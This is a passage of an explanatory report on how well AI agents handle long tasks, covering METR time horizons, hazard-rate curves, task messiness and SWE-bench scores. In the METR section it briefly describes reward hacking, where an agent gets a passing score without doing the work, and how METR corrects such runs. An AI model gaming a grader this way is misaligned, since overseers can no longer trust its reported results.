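Here t is the human time, λ sets the overall scale, and κ sets how the risk changes. A κ of 1 means constant risk, and a κ below 1 means the risk falls the longer the agent has survived. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people it was about 0.37.

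This persuaded Ord to change his mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. They do better on tasks beyond their 50% time horizon than his earlier model implied, but worse on shorter ones.

The choice of curve greatly affects predictions about long tasks. The table extends the same success rate on half-hour tasks to longer tasks in three ways. METR's curve uses a β of 1, and the Weibull curve uses a κ of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI models.

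| Curve | 8 hours, from 95% | 40 hours, from 95% | 8 hours, from 99% | 40 hours, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44% | 1.7% | 85% | 45% |
| METR's curve | 54% | 19% | 86% | 55% |
| Weibull | 76% | 49% | 95% | 87% |

An agent that solves 95% of half-hour tasks could thus have a 2% to 49% chance of solving a 40-hour task. With a κ of 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the Weibull figure drops from 49% to 7%.

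Existing results can't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. METR tried about a dozen alternatives in March 2026, and several predicted held-out results about equally well. The best was METR's usual curve with the same steepness for every model. Reasonable alternatives shortened recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These curves agree fairly well where there are many tasks but diverge where there are few.

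A few failures on easy tasks can also affect the estimated time horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A falling curve also can't show what happens within a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curves that Hamilton and Ord took as evidence of falling risk. Even tasks whose risk rises as the agent works can produce these curves.

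Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding in both of two attempts at a task is as likely as succeeding in one attempt at tasks of the same kind that are twice as long. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others. If double successes are more common than single successes on the longer tasks, the risk must be rising with length.

He found no evidence of falling risk in any model. For five leading models in METR's older data set, the results pointed to rising risk. In the newer set, this finding disappeared when he used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that a long task begins like a shorter one. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao adds that apparently rising risk could mean either that errors build up or that difficulty grows faster than human time.

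The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR's suite has none over 30 hours, and in early 2026 only about 5 of its 30 longest tasks had measured human times, according to the statistician who replied to Moss. METR found that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The estimates for the tasks that appear longest are probably too high on average, because a task can appear among the longest when its time was overestimated.

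METR replies that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so such errors have little effect on the measured pace of progress. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't show what happens on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the relationship between time and difficulty to stay the same. SWE-bench Verified requires a much larger extrapolation, because nearly all of its longest tasks count as two hours. A prediction for a 40-hour task extends the curve to 20 times that length.

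### Messy work

A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal and an environment that stays the same until the agent changes it. Real work often has neither. To see how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on 16 features that it calls messiness factors. They include:

- a limited resource that the agent can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses
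- a likely mistake that the agent can't undo
- surroundings that change even if the agent does nothing
- no ready way for the agent to check its answer
- real-time coordination with other agents or processes
- a need to find information that the agent couldn't know beforehand

Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent, so a task could score from 0 to 16. The mean was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

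Among tasks of the same length, each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. If the same effect continued, a project with 12 factors would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average METR task of the same length. This estimate is rough because the data stop at 8 factors and METR uses the straight line as an approximation.

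The estimate could also be too high. METR chose features that it expected to be difficult for the models of the time, which makes a strong negative effect more likely. Models with different weaknesses might show a smaller effect.

Models improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that models were not improving only at tidy exercises. But the gap in success rates between the two groups remained, and even the messier group included nothing resembling a research project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have treated its results on the more realistic tasks as its main finding.

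METR also found that longer tasks tend to be messier, probably for several reasons. The environment has more time to change during a long task. A long project involves more decisions than anyone can write down at the start, and the consequences of an early decision may appear only near the end. A long project is also more likely to need someone else's code, approval or knowledge. If each hour of work carried a 10% chance of such a complication, an 8-hour task would have a 57% chance of at least one, and a 40-hour task a 99% chance.

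METR didn't rate SWE-bench Verified on these factors, but a typical task in it would probably have few of them. The code doesn't change unless the agent edits it, the agent can undo its edits, and a program grades the result. OpenAI's screening also removed unclear issues. A curve fitted to the remaining tasks therefore shows how success changes as tidy work gets longer. Real work usually gets messier as it gets longer, so success on it probably falls faster.

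### Reliability or separate abilities

Researchers disagree about whether long work mainly requires doing short steps reliably or calls for abilities that short tasks hardly test.

The case for reliability starts from the constant-rate model, in which a small drop in the error rate lets an agent complete much longer tasks. Hamilton's results give this case some support. Stronger models had a lower risk of failure overall, but how their risk changed with task length showed no clear trend. Much of what looks like a special skill for long projects can also be broken into shorter steps, such as writing a plan, keeping notes, checking a result or asking a question, and an agent that does each of these reliably might need little else.

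Some people see planning, memory, handling unclear goals and coordination as separate abilities. They answer that an agent can be excellent at fixing bugs and still choose the wrong thing to build. In the failures METR examined, models often guessed how an unfamiliar tool worked and read its documentation only after an error. This wastes a few minutes in a short task, but in a long project a wrong assumption can shape weeks of work before anything fails.

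The evidence includes almost no work that requires coordination. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration. It asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who receives regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's measurements can't distinguish the two because none of its tasks involve a continuing exchange with a person.

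If reliability on short tasks almost entirely determined success on long ones, models with similar short-task scores should also have similar long-task scores. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 scored much higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the tasks labelled over an hour, despite scoring slightly lower on the shorter ones. This suggests that something besides short-task reliability matters, even for well-defined repairs. It is weak evidence that planning or memory in particular matters, because there are few long tasks and Sonnet 5 may have memorised more of the fixes.

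A better test would vary a task's length while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors during a run to see whether the agent recovers.

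## Tests on tasks that take people hours or days

In tests, the best models of 2026 can finish some software work that would take a person a week or more. Most of that work came with a precise goal and a quick way to check the result. Agents do much worse on the ordinary tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, completing just under half of those that take two to four hours. Most of the human times in these results are estimates, as they are on SWE-bench Verified, because timing people for days is slow and expensive.

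### METR's suite and its upper limit

METR's suite has more human timing data than most long-task tests. By March 2026, it had about 230 tasks, in 80 families of similar tasks, that take people from seconds to 30 hours. They come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists as SWAA (short computer tasks), HCAST (longer software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering).

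For most tasks, METR measures the human time by timing contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the rest, it uses estimates or test runs. Each agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR then looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, and reviewers correct the scores of the affected runs.

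The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released an expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of at least eight hours. Only about five of those have measured human times. METR also repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and moved its tests to different software. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, so the changes to the test made progress look about 22% faster.

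Even the revised suite soon had too few tasks that the best models failed. The table shows METR's results for three Anthropic models next to their scores on SWE-bench Verified. METR's result for Opus 4.5 comes from the original suite.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
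| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 93.9% | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. If a sample leaves out most of the long tasks that a model failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply. METR doubted that Opus 4.5 could have a horizon of 20 hours, but its suite had too few long tasks to rule that out.

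In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That model's result is therefore best read as a lower bound.

The pace surprised people who work on these measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes her January prediction that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she already considered her forecast much too conservative. But she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

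Some critics think the suite had too few tasks even before models reached its upper limit. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the original version had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, although the best models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025. SWE-bench Verified has three times as many tasks with that label, but METR's tasks are more varied, and METR timed people on most of its suite.

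### Week-long tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR responded by building a longer suite, which it described on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

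Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since no engineer has yet been timed on those tasks. The result for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends on an estimate that the tasks would take a person a week, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even if the tasks take half that long, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of 20 hours, longer than METR could measure reliably in May.

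The new suite also has open-ended tasks that a program can't score. In one, models design an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

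Models are improving at the design task, however. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably, METR might still not want to run a design that clears that bar. There are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish for work that is hard to verify.

Designing an evaluation may take a person no longer than one of the week-long coding tasks. But the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and running tests won't show whether that decision was good. If a model finished the coding task but failed at the design, the time a person needs for each would not be enough to predict the difference.

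### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro was meant to keep the format of SWE-bench Verified but use longer tasks. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories, and hidden tests determine whether a solution passes. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the tasks as work that may take a professional engineer hours to days.

That description is based on the size of the fixes, not on how long engineers took to write them. The benchmark excludes fixes of fewer than ten lines, and its creators report an average of 107 lines across about four files. *SWE-Touch* counts 361 lines, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Even the lower figure is about twice the average for SWE-bench Verified tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours, so many SWE-bench Pro tasks would probably get that label or a longer one.

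The size of a fix is only a rough guide to how long it takes, though. A few very large fixes can raise the average size a lot, and the added requirements leave the engineer fewer decisions to make. Some tasks may well take days, but without a time for each task, nobody can calculate a time horizon from the scores.

The benchmark separated strong models for a while. When it was released in September 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 24 points, compared with 13 on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.6's score left much less room for improvement.

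OpenAI's July audit then judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. If that is right, Mythos Preview must have passed some of the broken tasks, amounting to at least 8% of the public set, or nearly 60 tasks. As with SWE-bench Verified, the faults may have been milder than the auditors thought, or the models may have known details that the instructions left out. Either way, the last 20 or 30 points on SWE-bench Pro are poor evidence of how well models do long tasks.

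### Anthropic's tasks rated at 4 to 40 hours

Anthropic uses its own research tasks to decide whether a model could speed up AI development. In several, the model has to improve a piece of code as much as it can, and Anthropic has estimated how many hours an expert would need to reach certain results.

One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Opus 4.5's best result was about 252-fold, between the 8-hour and 40-hour levels.

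These ratings can easily mislead. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs 7 hours to get from a 4-fold to a 200-fold gain and another 32 to reach 300-fold, so most of the 40 hours go into the last and smallest relative improvement. A model that finds the right trick early could skip most of that work. The reported figure is also the model's best result, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, which is what a time horizon describes.

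In another task, the model speeds up the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speed-up would take a person 4 to 8 hours, and Opus 4.5 reached 16.5-fold. Nobody knows how long an expert would need for a 16.5-fold speed-up, or whether most experts could achieve it, so the result doesn't show that the model did four times as many hours of work.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model reached the passing threshold on two of the three tasks that Anthropic rates at 40 hours. The post concludes that the model's 50% time horizon is probably longer than 40 hours. But with two successes in three tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from 9% to 99%, so three tasks are too few to establish much. Using a much larger suite of tasks, METR estimated the same model's time horizon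 at 16 hours or more.

Anthropic describes even the tasks rated at many hours as only short pieces of a junior researcher's work. A researcher also has to choose such tasks, combine their results and notice when one no longer matters, and none of these tests covers those skills.

### Whole programs

Some of the longest tasks that agents have completed involve recreating existing software. In *MirrorCode* (2026), by Epoch AI and METR, an agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and has to write its own version that gives the same output. Hidden tests compare the two. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics tool with about 16,000 lines of code. The researchers guessed that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do the same.

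Two working weeks are 80 hours, more than six times Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite. The results are compatible because a 50% horizon averages over many kinds of task, and this one suits an agent unusually well. The agent can run the original program thousands of times to find out what the copy should do. Gotree is also open source, so the model may have seen its code in training. Separately, the guess is imprecise, with an upper end more than eight times the lower one.

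The best-documented program that AI agents have built from scratch is probably a C compiler, which translates code written in the programming language C into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked on the same code for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. Each copy chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a small file, so that the others wouldn't work on it.

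The resulting compiler had about 100,000 lines of code. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It also passed about 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried, including one written to break GCC, the standard open-source compiler.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he did a lot to make the project work. He collected the tests and rewrote their output so that the agents wouldn't get too much text. Because the agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran only a small sample. When new features kept breaking old ones, he set up automatic checks that rejected such changes.

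Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents were trying to compile the Linux kernel. This is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel failed to work, the bug had to involve the few files that the new compiler had handled. This let each agent work on a different bug.

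The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable file, were unreliable. Its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, fixes and new features often broke something else, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

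The compiler is strong evidence that agents can keep making progress on a large project for two weeks, but much weaker evidence of how many human hours they replaced. Carlini thought that writing it himself would have cost far more than $20,000, but nobody has timed an engineer building a comparable one. The agents also had advantages that most projects lack, including extensive tests, a fixed definition of the language and a working compiler to compare with. When they got stuck, someone noticed and changed the set-up.

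### Tasks from real jobs

Companies have begun to measure how well agents do the work that employees give them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

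In November, OpenAI published a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers where the agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

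The two posts are consistent because the September definition doesn't specify a success rate. An agent can complete some tasks that take people days while failing more than half of those that take an afternoon. The November figures are more useful for planning because they include the failures.

Claude Fable 5 solved 93% of the SWE-bench Verified repairs labelled 1 to 4 hours, about twice the success rate on the tasks at OpenAI. The OpenAI tasks are probably a little longer on average, but that can't explain such a large difference. Nobody had screened them for clear instructions and fair tests, and many were research rather than bug fixes. The models also differ, so the comparison is loose. The human times at OpenAI are very likely estimates too, since nobody needs to do a task by hand once an agent has done it.

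Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's measurements greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Faisal estimates the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

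The longer horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. He took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converted it into a METR horizon. Such conversions can be far off for strong models. Naam answers several objections, including that the index may not be the ideal measure and that some of the tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible.

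The gap also depends on the success rate. METR's usual curve can pass through both of OpenAI's figures, 80% success at about 15 minutes and 46% at about three hours. That curve has a β of about 0.6 and reaches 50% at a little over two hours. On this curve, agents at OpenAI would have an 80% horizon only a tenth as long as their 50% horizon, because they fail fairly often even on quick tasks and their success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer.

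Lack of context may explain part of this. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, a 16-minute task is measured in insiders' time, whereas METR's horizons are in outsiders' time. METR's contract baseliners needed 64 to 93 minutes more than its maintainers on the same issues. Adding that delay to the 16 minutes shrinks Naam's gap from more than thirtyfold to between fourfold and sevenfold. The correction is crude, since it comes from four comparisons in one repository, and it narrows the gap less for longer tasks. A two-hour task with that delay added would still take under four hours, a small fraction of the work week that GPT-6 Astra reached on METR's new suite.

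For a smaller test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and compared the results with what it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This test is stricter than most benchmarks, because a hidden test can pass work that an employer would send back. Maintainers likewise found that some SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the hidden tests were not good enough to accept.

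### Whether SWE-bench Verified picked the leaders

Between generations of models, the order of scores on SWE-bench Verified mostly matched the order on longer tasks. In tests by Vals AI, GPT-5 solved 69% of SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 solved 78.2%. On METR's suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview then led on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and METR's suite.

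Among models of similar age, SWE-bench Verified was a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored about the same, although METR's estimate of the task length Opus 4.6 can handle is more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5. The confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap widely, but this overstates the doubt about the difference because both models attempted many of the same tasks. Cotra also thought Opus 4.6 did far better than the earlier trend implied.

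Scores on the 45 tasks labelled over an hour were no better at showing which model had the longer horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 24 of them in Vals AI's tests and Opus 4.6 solved 19, yet METR found that Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex. The five-task gap could be luck. Vals AI and METR also used different scaffolds, which can change scores a great deal on SWE-bench Verified but may matter less on METR's tasks. According to a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared its own scaffolds with the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code and found no significant difference.

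The score gave only a vague forecast of how long a task a model could do. Converting Mythos Preview's 93.9% into a 50% horizon gives about 7 hours with one realistic slope and 35 hours with another. METR's result of at least 16 hours is compatible with that forecast, but so is almost any other plausible result.

Near-top scores on SWE-bench Verified give almost no information about how well models handle very large projects. Fable 5 solved 95% of the repairs, but even its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only 0.57 out of 1 on the very large tasks of FrontierSWE v2, which leaves room to distinguish between models on that benchmark.

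### The cost of timing long work

Timing people on long tasks takes a great deal of paid work. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and half of all attempts failed. Even if every task took only eight hours, it would need:

31 × 6 × 8 = 1,488 hours

If the tasks took 40 hours each, the total would be 7,440 hours, or about four years of full-time work. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $744,000. A 50% success rate is also optimistic, because often fewer than half of METR's baseliners succeed on long tasks. According to a reply to the comment about scaffolds in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's incomplete set of human times has already taken several researcher-years of work.

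Long tasks are harder to time as well as expensive to test. An engineer who works on a task for a week will take breaks, answer messages and think about the problem outside work, so it's less clear which hours to count. Few skilled people can leave their job for a week to repeat work that somebody has already done. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks twice as long as the best model can handle will also be out of date in less than four months.

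Estimates are therefore likely to remain the norm for long tasks, except in small benchmarks such as *FrontierFinance*, so it matters how much error they introduce. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting the baseliners' failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 15 to 18. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6's anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

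He could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. Recent models' horizons depend on the hardest tasks, so their true lead over older models would be larger than in METR's figures, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.
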